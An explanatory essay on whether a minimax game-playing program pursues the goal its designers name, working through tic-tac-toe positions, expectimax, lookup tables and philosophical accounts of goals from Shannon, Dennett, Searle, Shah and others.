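# Does a game-playing search program pursue the goal its designers name?

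## What is a minimax program, and what goal do its designers name?

A minimax program plays two-player games, such as chess or tic-tac-toe, by looking ahead. It goes through its available moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those replies, and so on to the end of the game, then plays the move whose worst outcome is best. Most people who build or teach such programs would say that the program tries to win. That may be literally true, or it may be a loose description of a calculation that involves no more wanting than long division does. The program may also pursue a goal slightly different from the one its designers name.

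Designers have talked this way from the beginning. The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how a computer could play chess before any machine could play it well. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) wrote that he chose chess partly because the problem is sharply defined, both in its moves and in "the ultimate goal (checkmate)". Course notes still describe the goal like this. Stanford's *Games I* tells students that it doesn't matter how many pieces they capture, because the goal is just to checkmate the opponent's king. Liu, in *Adversarial Search*, describes the goal state of an ordinary search as "a terminal state that is a win". This report calls the goal that designers state in this way the named goal. Designers state it in English, and nobody gives that statement to the computer.

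### What the program contains

Helmert (2026), in *Board Games*, defines a game by seven things: a set of positions, a set of moves, a rule giving the position each move leads to, a starting position, a set of terminal positions where the game is over, a function that gives whose turn it is, and a utility function. The first six determine a game tree. The starting position is at the top, each legal move is a branch down to a new position, and each path from top to bottom is one complete game.

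The utility function gives a number to each finished game and to nothing else. For tic-tac-toe, *Games and Adversarial Search A* (Lathrop, 2019) uses +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The coded utility is this function as the programmer wrote it. Let the program play X, so +1 means three in a row for X.

An unfinished position has no utility of its own, so the program works one out from the positions below it. Write V(s) for the value of position s, u(s) for the coded utility, and s+a for the position that results when someone plays move a in s. The minimax recursion is then:

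```
V(s) = u(s)                        if the game is over at s
V(s) = max over moves a of V(s+a)  if X is to move
V(s) = min over moves a of V(s+a)  if O is to move
```

The minimum in the last line is there because the game is zero-sum: whatever X gains O loses, so O's best reply is the one that leaves X worst off. As a program, the whole thing comes to this:

```
utility(s):
    if X has three in a row: return +1
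    if O has three in a row: return -1
    return 0

value(s):
    if s is over:     return utility(s)
    if X is to move:  return the largest value(s+a) over legal moves a
    if O is to move:  return the smallest value(s+a) over legal moves a

choose(s):
    return the legal move a with the largest value(s+a)
```

Only the first function represents winning, as a test for three marks in a row with a number assigned to it. The other two functions would run just as well on any numbers.

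Shannon described the same procedure as working backward from the end of the game. He noted that every chess position must be a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw with correct play, and he wrote these as +1, −1 and 0. Nobody can carry out this calculation for chess. Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 continuations from the opening position, and that a machine checking one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to get through them. Chess programs therefore stop early and use an evaluation function to estimate how good the unfinished position is. Tic-tac-toe needs no such estimate. The players can fill the nine squares in at most 9! = 362,880 orders, and Lathrop calls an exact solution "quite reasonable". This makes the question of goals much easier to study, since a tic-tac-toe program can calculate every consequence of every move.

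### One position by hand

Number the squares 1 to 9 by rows. X holds 1 and 2, O holds 4 and 5, and X is to move.

```
 X | X | 3
---+---+---
 O | O | 6
---+---+---
 7 | 8 | 9
```

Square 3 completes the top row. The game ends there, the coded utility returns +1, and no search is necessary.

Square 6 blocks O's middle row, and now the program has to look further. X threatens to complete the top row, so O must take 3 to avoid losing on the next move. That gives O squares 3 and 5 on the diagonal, with 7 still empty, so X must take 7 to stop O from winning. Only 8 and 9 remain, and the game is a draw whichever one O takes. Since neither side could have done better along the way, square 6 is worth 0.

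Squares 7, 8 and 9 are each worth −1, because none of them blocks the middle row and O then wins by playing 6.

The program takes the largest of these five numbers and plays 3. The losing moves can still lead to wins for X. After X plays 7, the game can end in seventeen ways, and X wins four of them, each time because O failed both to win and to block. The recursion gives these four wins no weight. Course notes from the University of Vermont explain that X cannot reach the winning paths in a similar tree because O will choose a move that closes them off.

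### In what sense it maximises expected utility

A standard definition makes a rational agent one that chooses the action with the highest expected utility, given what it knows. UCF's *Utilities and rationality*, a set of slides from the University of Central Florida, uses it for agents in general. To get the expected utility of a move, one multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up. If X plays a and O may give any of several replies r, then

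```
EU(a) = sum over replies r of P(r | a) × V(s+a+r)
```

where P(r | a) is the probability of reply r after move a. (If a ends the game at once, EU(a) is simply the utility of that ending.) Minimax is what remains of this formula when P puts probability 1 on the reply that is worst for X and 0 on all the others. So a minimax program is an expected-utility maximiser of a peculiar kind. It maximises utility given certainty that the opponent replies as well as possible. After X on square 7, it counts O on 6 as a sure thing.

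It is less clear whether the program should be credited with that certainty. The code stores no probabilities and has the word "smallest" where they would go. One can equally well say that the program has no view about the opponent and takes the move with the best guarantee. Helmert states the result this way, saying that the player gets at least the computed value no matter how the opponent plays, and exactly that value if the opponent plays perfectly. Both descriptions give the same number for every move, so no game could show which is right. Crediting the program with certainty also has an odd consequence, because its forecast of O comes from X's own utility function. Unlike ordinary beliefs about other people, what the program "expects" the human opponent to do would change if a programmer changed that function, even if the human stayed the same.

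Expectimax is a variant of minimax that uses probabilities. It replaces minimax's smallest value with an average, weighted by how likely each result is. It suits dice, wheels that may slip, and opponents who move at random. Stanford's example is a game with three bins, in which you choose a bin and the other player gives you one of the two numbers in it. Bin A holds −50 and 50, bin B holds 1 and 3, and bin C holds −5 and 15. Minimax picks B, which guarantees at least 1. If the other player is assumed to pick at random, expectimax picks C, whose average is 5, compared with 2 for B and 0 for A. Someone who thought the other player was a friend would pick A and hope for 50. All three choices are attempts to get the largest number possible, and they differ only in the assumption about what the other player will do.

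A program can score lower if it treats a random opponent as hostile or a hostile one as random. Against the random player, minimax's choice of B earns 2 on average, where C would have earned 5. Against a hostile player, C earns −5. The University of Washington's *ExpectiMax* (2024) reports a small classroom test of this with the video game Pacman, in which ghosts chase the player. Against a random ghost, both kinds of program won all five of their games, with average scores of 493 for minimax and 503 for expectimax. Against a hostile ghost, minimax won all five again, while expectimax won one and averaged −303. Each pairing played only five games, and the programs searched only four levels deep and used an evaluation function. Still, the results are a reason to be careful about inferring a program's goal from how well it does, because expectimax had the same goal when it lost four of its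 five games against the hostile ghost as when it won all five against the random one.

In games like backgammon, which have both dice and an opponent, a program can average over the dice rolls and still take the minimum over the opponent's moves. This method is called expectiminimax. Helmert notes in a companion lecture on games of chance that it keeps minimax's guarantees, but only in expectation.

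In the example position, the two methods choose the same move through very different calculations. Suppose O picks an empty square at random each turn, and X knows this.

| X plays | Minimax value | Expectimax value against a random O |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | +1 |
| 6 | 0 | +3/4 |
| 7 | −1 | +1/4 |
| 8 | −1 | +1/8 |
| 9 | −1 | +1/8 |

If X takes square 7, a quarter of the time O happens to play 6 and wins. Another quarter of the time O takes 3, which blocks the top row, and X can hold the draw. In the remaining half, X completes the top row. The average value is (−1 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4, or +1/4. Squares 8 and 9 score slightly lower because, after O takes 3, O threatens to win on both 6 and 7 and X can block only one of them. So a move that minimax scores as a certain loss can have a positive value for expectimax. Both programs still play 3, so someone watching the board couldn't tell which one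 was running.

Minimax also differs from expectimax in how it uses utilities. For minimax, as UCF points out, only their order matters. For expectimax, their sizes matter too. If the 15 in bin C is lowered to 6, the ranking of all six numbers stays the same and minimax still picks B. But C now averages only 0.5, so expectimax switches to B. Stanford scores a win at chess as plus infinity, while Lathrop scores a win as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. Because only the order matters, a minimax program that searched to the end of the game would have the same best moves under either scoring. Its utility function amounts to a ranking of win, then draw, then loss, so it makes no sense to ask how much more the program values a win than a draw.

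### Three things "its goal" can mean

The named goal and the coded utility differ, although people switch between them without noticing. Helmert's summary describes both players as trying to reach a terminal position "with maximal utility", while Shannon and Stanford describe them as trying to give checkmate. This switch usually does no harm, because programmers write the utility function to express the named goal. UCF describes utilities as a way to summarise an agent's goals.

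However, the coded utility does not exactly match the named goal. "Win the game" does not specify how to value a draw, while the coded utility does. A programmer who took the named goal literally might have written +1 for a win and 0 for everything else. In the example position, that program would also play 3, but it would rate squares 6, 7, 8 and 9 all at 0, and so would not prefer a draw to a defeat. The coded utility also does not rank a win now above a win later, a preference most human players would take for granted. Shannon remarked that for a perfect player "a smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one".

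This can make a program delay a win. If X has squares 1 and 5, O has 2 and 3, and it is X's turn, X can win immediately by taking 9. Taking 4 also wins, but one turn later, because it creates three threats and O can block only one. Both moves are worth +1. In Helmert's pseudocode, a new move replaces the best one so far only if its value is strictly higher, so a program that tries the squares in numerical order will choose 4 over 9. It will still win, but a spectator who assumed it was trying to win as fast as possible would have wrongly predicted 9.

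That spectator was using "goal" in another sense, to mean the aim that best predicts the program's moves. For Shah (2018), saying that an agent pursues a goal means that we can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. The goal need not appear in the code. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* similarly distinguishes a behavioural understanding of goals, which is about predicting what an agent does, from a mechanistic one, which is about how the agent represents and uses the goal. If the coded utility is a goal at all, it is one in the mechanistic sense. The named goal is a fact about the designers, and would be the same even if a typing error had made the program play to lose.

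The question is therefore whether the named goal matches either of the other two. The answer may depend on how the program is built, so this report compares three designs. A rule-reading program is a minimax program that takes the rules as input, including what counts as winning, as programs do in the general game playing competitions that Helmert dates back to 2005. A fixed-target program is a minimax program whose test for winning is written into the code, like the two three-in-a-row lines above, and does not change when the rules do. A lookup table is a stored list that gives one move for each position, with no search.

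Shannon considered such a table for chess, which he called a "dictionary", and gave it up only because it would need some 10^43 entries. A table for tic-tac-toe is easy to build, and *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees* (Lomont, 2024) gives an unbeatable player with 22 entries. UCF notes more generally that a designer can build a perfectly rational agent by writing down its behaviour, without representing a utility. Shah compares a table of this sort with a minimax player that reads the rules, and asks what each would do if completing a row meant losing. Under the ordinary rules the two play identically. In the example position, a table copied from minimax puts X on square 3, as do both search programs.

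## Does the code settle the question, or the behaviour, or neither?

The two search programs and the lookup table make the same move in the example position, but whether all three are trying to win depends on what it takes to have a goal, which philosophers and AI researchers dispute. Some look inside the system for an objective and a search that uses it. Others, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, ask only whether ascribing the goal helps predict what the system does. A third group says that such a machine has no goal of its own, because only the people who built it or use it want anything.

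### Looking inside

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give a widely used structural definition of an optimiser in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They wanted to know when a neural network, whose inner workings come from training rather than from a programmer, is itself an optimiser. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

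A minimax program easily fits this description. The possibilities are the legal moves, and the objective is the coded utility, a few lines that anyone who can read code can inspect.

Identifying a program's goal from its structure also avoids judging by results, which would have been misleading for expectimax in the Pacman games. A program that searches for wins but stops too early has a different structure from one that doesn't search for wins at all.

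The code can also settle how specifically to state the goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask how anyone could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by some margin or in under a certain number of minutes. The tic-tac-toe program's code shows that its utility has no term for margin or time, which is why the program could choose a slower win through square 4 over a win on square 9.

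Finding a function called `utility` in the code isn't enough to establish which goal the program pursues. The program runs two searches over that function, one for high scores and one, when it works out O's replies, for low scores. Someone going only by what the code contains could just as well conclude that its goal is for O to win. That conclusion is wrong because only the search for high scores ends in a move on the board, while the search for low scores merely supplies it with numbers. To count as the program's goal, an objective therefore has to control the moves the program makes as well as appear in its code.

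In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticised programmers for giving procedures and data structures names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then treating the names as evidence that the program understood something or had a goal. He suggested renaming the procedure or data structure with a meaningless label such as G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it did what the old name described.

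If `utility` is renamed G0034 and `value` is renamed G0035, the tic-tac-toe program plays exactly as before, so its play doesn't depend on those names. A patient reader could still work out what G0034 is for, because it returns its highest number when three Xs stand in a line, and the program always makes the move with the highest guaranteed number. If someone swaps the +1 and the −1 inside G0034, square 3 drops from the best score to the worst, and the program plays elsewhere. McDermott's warning applies fully to a different sort of program, one with `GOAL = "win"` at the top and no other line that uses it, because deleting that line would not change what the program does.

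A program may not be pursuing a goal even if its objective controls its moves. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah accepts that an agent that searches over its actions and takes the one that scores best will usually be goal-directed, but mentions as an exception one that selects actions beginning with the letter "A". That agent's search uses an explicit measure and determines what it does, yet it would be strange to say that the agent is pursuing anything.

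A chess example shows what is wrong with it. In modern notation, the only moves that begin with A are moves by a pawn on the a-file, such as a4. A program that searched for moves beginning with A would push that pawn whenever it could. If the same program used the older English notation, which writes the opening move a4 as P-QR4, no move would begin with A and the program would have nothing to aim for, although the board, the pieces and the rules would be unchanged.

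One commenter on Shah's essay suggested repairing the definition by requiring, roughly, that the measure of goodness not depend on how the system represents its actions. The letter-A program fails this test, but the tic-tac-toe utility passes. Numbering the squares from the bottom right instead of the top left, and adjusting the list of winning lines to match, leaves the value of every position unchanged. It does change the program's choice of 4 over 9, because the program would now try the old square 9 first and win at once. So the repaired definition counts winning as part of the goal but not the delay in winning, which seems right.

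The same commenter asked whether any counterexample had nothing to do with representation. A possible one is a program that searches its legal moves for the free square nearest the top left corner. Its objective is about the board itself, whatever the squares are called. It still seems a stretch to call this pursuing a goal, because the program doesn't evaluate what will happen after its move.

A more demanding structural account would therefore require several abilities, each a matter of degree. The system would have to represent itself as part of the world, consider long sequences of actions, choose among them by their outcomes, give weight to distant effects, stick to one plan, and revise the plan when circumstances change. The tic-tac-toe program does well on some of these. It considers every continuation, ranks them by how they end, and repeats the search on each turn. But it has no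 representation of the computer it runs on or the person it is playing, and it considers nothing beyond the end of the game. Nobody has settled how much of this a system needs before it has a goal.

Shah says that search for the highest score is neither necessary nor sufficient for goal-directed behaviour. It isn't necessary because many people pursue goals although "there is no goal baked into the brain" for choosing their actions. If the structural definition were right that only a system with an explicit objective can have a goal, and brains contain no utility function, then no human has ever tried to win a game of chess. At most, we can reasonably claim that having such an objective and choosing by it is one way of having a goal, which would be enough to say that a minimax program has one.

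Reading the code would help much less with a trained network, which has no readable lines to inspect. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss an attempt by Xu and Rivera to detect goal-directedness from a network's activations, the numbers passing through it as it runs. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to tell networks trained with sparse loss functions from networks trained with dense ones (a loss function is the measure of error that training reduces). They assumed that sparse loss functions go with goal-directedness. If that assumption is wrong, a classifier can identify the loss function accurately and still be wrong about goals. To train a classifier to detect goals, someone must first decide which examples count as having them, which is the original problem.

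### Looking at what predicts the moves

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways a person playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player would trace the effects of electrical energy through the machine until it printed a move. This would work in principle but would be a "pointless and herculean labor", and people normally keep the physical stance for breakdowns, as when someone predicts that nothing will happen because the machine isn't plugged in. From the design stance, the player would work through the program's instructions, assuming that everything functions as it should. From the intentional stance, the player would also assume that the design is good, and would work out the most rational move given the machine's goals and information.

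The goals might be checkmate, winning pieces and defence, weighted in some way, and some of the information might be wrong. Dennett calls it a small step from here to describing the information as the computer's beliefs and the goals as its desires. He says that by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict by following the instructions, so a human player's best hope was to treat the machine rather like an intelligent opponent.

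Dennett thinks doubts about whether the computer really has desires are "misplaced". His definition requires only that people can explain and predict the system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Someone who objects to the word "desires" can talk about "goal-specifications" instead and will arrive at the same predictions.

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, sets out a serious argument for this view before criticising it. Suppose that wanting to win consisted in running a particular kind of program in one's head. People differ in their nature and upbringing, so psychologists might well discover that no two chess players run the same program. The players would then not share a desire to win, or perhaps would have no desires at all. Dennett's account avoids this absurd conclusion because it lets us ascribe a desire without committing ourselves to any claim about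 the machinery underneath. This is the same objection to the structural definition that Shah makes using the brain, but Stich's version is better because it doesn't depend on what brains turn out to contain.

The intentional stance works in the example position, where someone who has never seen the code, but knows the rules and assumes that the program wants to win, will predict square 3. It does badly at the start of the game. All nine opening moves lead to a draw with correct play, so wanting to win gives a player with perfect foresight no reason to prefer any of them. Dennett concedes that predictions fail when the goals and information "do not dictate any one best move". A person who wanted to win would probably open with whichever move gives a careless opponent the most chances to go wrong. The minimax program will open on whatever square it tries first, which a reader of the code can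 predict but someone who only assumes that it wants to win cannot.

Dennett's main reason for taking the intentional stance in 1971 was that nothing else was practical, but the tic-tac-toe program is simple enough to follow by hand. Given the rules of chess and unlimited time, the same functions would play chess. It would be odd if only the chess program had a goal, merely because people can keep track of nine squares and not sixty-four. Shah describes a general pattern in which people stop calling something intelligent once they understand how it works. He points out that "it is pursuing a goal" can mean that we know so little about a system that this is our best guess, or that predictions based on the goal are accurate, and only the second meaning is a claim about the system.

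Dennett later held that describing a system in terms of beliefs and desires can be accurate. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, summarises his mature position, including a thought experiment about Martians so intelligent that they can predict every human movement from physics alone. To them, people would be as simple as thermostats are to us, and they would have no use for beliefs and desires. Dennett argues that they would still be missing a real pattern in human behaviour. The same applies to someone who has traced every line of the tic-tac-toe code. Even if they can predict each move another way, it is still true that the program never misses a forced win.

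A drawback of this position is that a thermostat also qualifies, if only barely. It "wants" the room at a certain temperature and "believes" it is too cold. Dennett accepts this and says that no sharp line separates thermostats from people.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks Dennett should not have accepted that a thermostat has wants and thoughts. Bennett's unity condition allows talk of wants and thoughts only where it brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. If an animal waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water, that one rule covers every case, and there is no need to mention a desire for food. But suppose an animal runs after food in one place, swims or climbs for it in another, and responds now to a smell and now to a sound. These situations share only the fact that the animal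 can do something to get food, and the movements share only a tendency to get it, so the condition allows us to explain them by a desire for food. A thermostat fails the condition because it always responds to the same input in the same way.

The tic-tac-toe program looks more like the hunting animal. The positions from which X can force a win share no single arrangement of marks, and X does not play the same square in all of them. Their common feature is that a win is available and X's move keeps it available. The code is a simple mechanism covering every case, and Bennett quotes a remark by Dennett that "a much too simple mechanical explanation" counts against a description in terms of desires. But the code contains a test for three in a row and would not work without one, so explaining the moves by the code still means explaining them by reference to winning. The program meets the unity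 condition, though within a very small world. Dennett calls the rationality of chess computers "pinched and artificial", since a chess computer is just a machine for playing chess, "which no man or animal is".

Neither Dennett nor Bennett can distinguish a program that searches from one that does not if they look only at play under the ordinary rules. Stich illustrates this with an example of Dennett's, in which two robots imitate a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely resemble Mary's. Sally produces the same outputs by a quite different kind of computation, although its delays and errors may not match Mary's. From the intentional stance all three are the same, and Mary's beliefs and desires predict the actions of each equally well. Stich takes this as a sign that Dennett has turned beliefs and desires into convenient fictions. He wants to keep much of Dennett's theory but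 remove its instrumentalism (the idea that desires are only tools for prediction) and its "unfortunate infatuation with idealized rationality".

The philosopher Ned Block used an extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. In his imagined test, a judge types messages to a machine for an hour. Only finitely many conversations can fit into an hour of typing, so in principle a team of programmers could write down every one in which the machine's replies make sense. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. It would do as well in the test as an intelligent person. Block thought it obvious that the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, and that whatever intelligence it displayed belonged to the programmers.

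Block's argument also applies to goals, because a stored table can match any finite run of play. Shannon's chess dictionary is Block's machine with chess moves in place of sentences. The usual reply is that such tables are far too large to exist, so it doesn't matter if a theory gets them wrong. Block answered that a merely possible machine is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is. The reply also fails for tic-tac-toe, because its table fits on a page.

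Someone who agrees with Dennett would do better to examine more of the program's behaviour. A lookup table has answers only for the cases somebody put into it, but on Shah's account, knowing a program's goal should let us predict its behaviour in new cases too. The prediction has to be made before the program moves, because any record of past moves maximises some utility function.

A commenter on Shah's essay defended the table differently, arguing that making it, or even specifying it, must have involved goal-directed behaviour. Shah agreed that those moves had been chosen from all the possible ones according to some goal, but added that the goal need not be inside the AI system.

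### Whose goal is it?

If the goal behind a table belongs to whoever wrote it, the same might be said of a search program. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (Alexander, 2011) makes a well-known case for this view. It describes a robot that moves forward, scans with a camera, and fires a laser at anything whose blue component is above a certain threshold. Anyone watching would say that its purpose is to rid the world of blue objects. But when the robot enters a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram, it ignores the projector and shoots at the hologram, and it does this every time it enters. If someone fits a colour-inverting lens over the camera, the robot doesn't try to prevent or correct for this, and starts shooting at yellow things. Adding a side module with human-level intelligence makes no difference, because the original code still controls the laser.

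Alexander concludes that the robot is not minimising anything and calls it "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". One could attribute a more complicated goal to it, such as minimising whatever registers as blue in its current visual system except for holograms, but he regards this as overfitting. If the Department of Homeland Security built the robot to attack terrorists in blue uniforms, that goal belonged to the department, not the robot.

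This argument is weaker against a minimax program than it first appears. One commenter observed that the robot's decisions do not depend on what would follow from them, whereas a minimax program's decisions depend only on that. Another, Wei Dai, proposed replacing Alexander's robot with one that pictures the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. This robot would behave in exactly the same way, even firing at the hologram, although it chooses its actions by their predicted results. So firing at the hologram does not show that a robot has no goal, since a robot with a goal and a poor model of the world would make the same mistake. The real evidence that Alexander's robot has no goal is its code, which contains no predictions. A minimax program's code does contain them, so by that standard the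 program has a goal.

The philosopher John Searle made a more general argument that would apply to any program, however sophisticated. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined a man who knows no Chinese but gives sensible written answers to Chinese questions by following a rulebook for manipulating the characters. Searle held that a computer likewise manipulates symbols by their shapes without understanding them, and that the symbols have meaning only because the people who program and use the machine interpret them. Philosophers call this derived meaning, as opposed to the original meaning that Searle thinks human thoughts have.

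Tic-tac-toe provides an unusually clean example. Consider a game in which two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, no number can be used twice, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Write the numbers in the squares like this:

```
 2 | 7 | 6
---+---+---
 9 | 5 | 1
---+---+---
 4 | 3 | 8
```

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers in the square do. The tic-tac-toe program can therefore play the number game with the same search and utility function, if someone translates numbers into squares for its input and squares back into numbers for its output. In the example position, X would hold 2 and 7, O would hold 9 and 5, and the program would take 6 to make 15. The people who set up the program decide whether this is a game of lines or a game of sums, because nothing inside the machine determines it.

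Searle is right, then, that "three in a row" is not something the program could mean by itself. But the two games have exactly the same structure, so any sequence of moves that wins one also wins the other. The example therefore does not weaken the claim that the program selects moves to reach a certain kind of ending, however people describe it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* reports a related point from Dennett, that a thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank if it were attached to different equipment. The mechanism becomes harder to transfer to another job as it gains more ways of sensing temperature and acting on it. How firmly a system's internal states are tied to one subject is therefore a matter of degree, and a tic-tac-toe program's states are tied very loosely.

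John Haugeland, another philosopher, objected instead that computers "don't give a damn", which he called the trouble with artificial intelligence in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979). When the tic-tac-toe program loses, nothing bad happens to it. The −1 for a loss is only a number smaller than 0. A professional hired to play chess might not care about the result either, but would be playing for something that mattered to them, such as the fee, and the program contains nothing of the sort.

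A minimax program does not mind whether it wins. This seems a good reason to deny that it *wants* to win in the way a person does, but a weaker reason to deny that it pursues winning. A system can choose means to an end, and change them when its opponent does something new, without minding the outcome. If having a goal requires minding the outcome, then no minimax program has a goal, regardless of how it plays.

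Dennett's reply to Searle and others is that human purposes are derived too. If a derived goal is not a real one, people have no real goals either. He imagines someone who wants to be frozen until the year 2401 and builds a mobile robot to carry the capsule and keep it safe. The person will be unconscious, so the robot has to find its own energy and make its own plans, but its goals all come from that person's wish to survive. Dennett thinks people stand in much the same relation to natural selection, which shaped them for reasons that were not theirs. Bennett quotes him as calling the reader "just a product of natural selection, whose intentionality is thus derivative".

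Bennett does not believe that human wants depend on evolution in this way. People explained each other's actions by wants and beliefs for centuries before anyone thought of natural selection. He also shows how to settle what an animal wants without knowing its history. Suppose an animal snaps at flies and sometimes at small pieces of bark blown past by the wind. It might be after flies and making mistakes, or after anything small and dark. If it also catches flies in several other ways, and passes up every other chance to eat bark, it is after flies.

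Either way, the argument from origins fails. If Dennett is right, something can have a goal that it got from elsewhere, and if Bennett is right, where a goal came from doesn't settle whether something has it. Bennett does think origins matter in one respect. A pattern in behaviour supports predictions only if it is more than a coincidence, and evolution or learning can explain why an animal that has got food in many ways so far will probably get it in a new way tomorrow. He notes in passing that special creation could explain this too. A program is specially created, and its designers' wish to build something that wins explains why the pattern in its moves is not a coincidence. That explanation is compatible with the program's having a goal as well.

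The program's goal can differ from its designers', as it would if a typing error swapped the +1 for a win with the −1 for a loss. It is more informative to say that such a program succeeds in losing than that it consistently fails to win, because the goal of losing predicts its next move, which the designers' goal does not predict. Anyone who thinks the designers' goal is the only one has to give the less informative description.

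### What would count as evidence

For someone who judges a minimax program by its internal workings, the code provides most of the evidence, since it contains an objective and a search that uses it, while the lookup table contains neither. The remaining question is whether the objective really controls the moves, which can be tested by changing only the objective and seeing whether the moves change to suit it. If the program kept playing for the old ending, that would count against the claim that it pursues the named goal, whatever the function was called.

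Someone who judges a program's goal by whether it predicts the program's moves needs to see moves in unfamiliar situations where different goals would lead to different moves. The choice of square 3 in the example position provides almost no such evidence. Changing what counts as winning would be much more informative, as long as the prediction is recorded beforehand.

Searle and Haugeland would not accept any of this. Neither the program's moves nor changes in them could show that the symbols mean something to the machine or that it minds losing, and the tests in the rest of this report cannot supply that evidence. What the designers wanted is a separate question, which we can answer by asking them. Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical for a different reason. They hold that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, only an indication of how well a formal model fits the system it describes.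 Even so, some models fit better than others, and we can test "it plays to win" by changing the rules and checking whether it still fits.

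## What happens when winning is redefined?

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah imagines a minimax player and a lookup table that play ordinary tic-tac-toe identically. He then reverses the win condition, so that whoever gets three in a row loses. He says the minimax player still plays perfectly, while the table "will lose against any opponent with half a brain". So only the minimax player looks as if it is trying to win. The table could still be described as trying to follow its own list of moves, which Shah calls a "weird complicated goal" that may not count as one.

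Shah's claim about the table is easy to check and could have been stronger. Suppose someone copies the table from the minimax program described earlier, which tries squares in numerical order. All nine openings are worth 0 under the ordinary rules, so the table's first move is square 1. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, O's only safe reply is then the centre. After any of the other seven replies, X can force three in a row, and the table contains the moves that do it. Three in a row loses the reversed game, so an opponent can beat the table by replying anywhere except the centre and then playing any moves at all. Someone choosing squares at random would have at least a seven in eight chance of winning.

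The claim about the minimax player depends on Shah's player looking at the rules, which minimax does not require. The fixed-target program runs the same search, but its test for winning is part of its code. If the players agree that three in a row now loses, it will keep trying to complete a row. Searching alone therefore does not explain why Shah's player adapts.

### The example position with the result reversed

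Here is the example position again, with X to move.

```
 X | X | 3
---+---+---
 O | O | 6
---+---+---
 7 | 8 | 9
```

Under the reversed rule, square 3 completes the top row and loses at once, so it is worth −1.

Square 6 also loses, but more slowly. It leaves 3, 7, 8 and 9, and each player will take two of them. O takes two squares in the bottom row, X has to take the third, and then only square 3 is left for X.

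If X plays 7, 8 or 9 instead, square 6 stays open, and O has to avoid it because taking it would complete the middle row. X has to avoid 3. With correct play, the game is a draw. For instance, if X plays 7 and O replies on 3, X can take 6, and the players then take one each of 8 and 9 without completing a line.

| X plays | Value under ordinary rules | Value under reversed rules |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | −1 |
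| 6 | 0 | −1 |
| 7, 8 or 9 | −1 | 0 |

The program has to search again with the new result at the end of each game, because the rule change affects both players. Just flipping the signs of the old values would make square 7 a win, when it is only a draw. Square 7 used to lose because O would reply on 6, but O now avoids that move.

The rule-reading program does this and plays 7, 8 or 9. Minimax gives all three squares the same score, so if the program tries them in numerical order, it plays 7. A person hoping for a mistake would prefer 8 or 9, because each leaves O only one reply that doesn't lose, while 7 leaves three.

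The fixed-target program plays 3 and loses at once because its aim was to get three in a row, not to win. Under the ordinary rules the two are the same, so its designers could say it was trying to win without anyone noticing the difference.

This may seem unfair to the fixed-target program. A person who hadn't heard about the new rule would also take square 3, and we wouldn't conclude that they cared about rows more than about winning. We would conclude that they were misinformed. But we could tell that person about the rule, and they would then play differently. The rule-reading program is in the same situation, since it too will play 3 until someone gives it the new rules. The fixed-target program has no input through which anyone could tell it what now counts as winning. Someone would have to rewrite the code, and the result would be a program with a different target. (A change that the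 program's game model cannot represent at all is a harder case.)

Another objection is that the new rules gave the rule-reading program a new goal. On this view, it aimed to complete a row in one game and to avoid completing one in the next, so it never had the goal of winning as such. But the program can also be described as having a single goal throughout, to reach whichever ending scores highest under the rules. Both descriptions predict the same moves once the rules are known, but only the second predicts that, in a game whose rules nobody has written yet, the program will play for whatever those rules reward. That is a good reason to prefer the second description. It is also closer to what designers usually mean by "win the game", since a game's rules determine who has won.

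### Changing the moves instead

A different test is to change the legal moves but keep the ordinary win condition. Suppose the players agree that nobody may use square 3 for the rest of the game. X can no longer complete the top row, and O is threatening to complete the middle one. X's only good move is now square 6, which blocks O and leads to a draw, while 7, 8 and 9 all lose.

Suppose the fixed-target program takes its legal moves from the rules and has only its test for winning written into the code. Then both it and the rule-reading program will find square 6. The table still has 3 stored for this position, although 3 is no longer a legal move.

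| Build | Ordinary rules | Square 3 closed | Three in a row loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-reading program | 3, wins | 6, draws | 7, 8 or 9, draws |
| Fixed-target program | 3, wins | 6, draws | 3, loses |
| Lookup table | 3, wins | 3, illegal | 3, loses |

Closing the square tests whether a program can find new means to the same end. The fixed-target program can and the table can't, which is a reason to say that the program pursues a goal and the table does not. Reversing the result tests which end a program pursues, and the fixed-target program turns out to pursue the wrong one. An experimenter needs both changes to tell all three builds apart. With the reversed rule alone, the fixed-target program and the table would look the same, even though, of the two, only the program can work out new ways to make a row.

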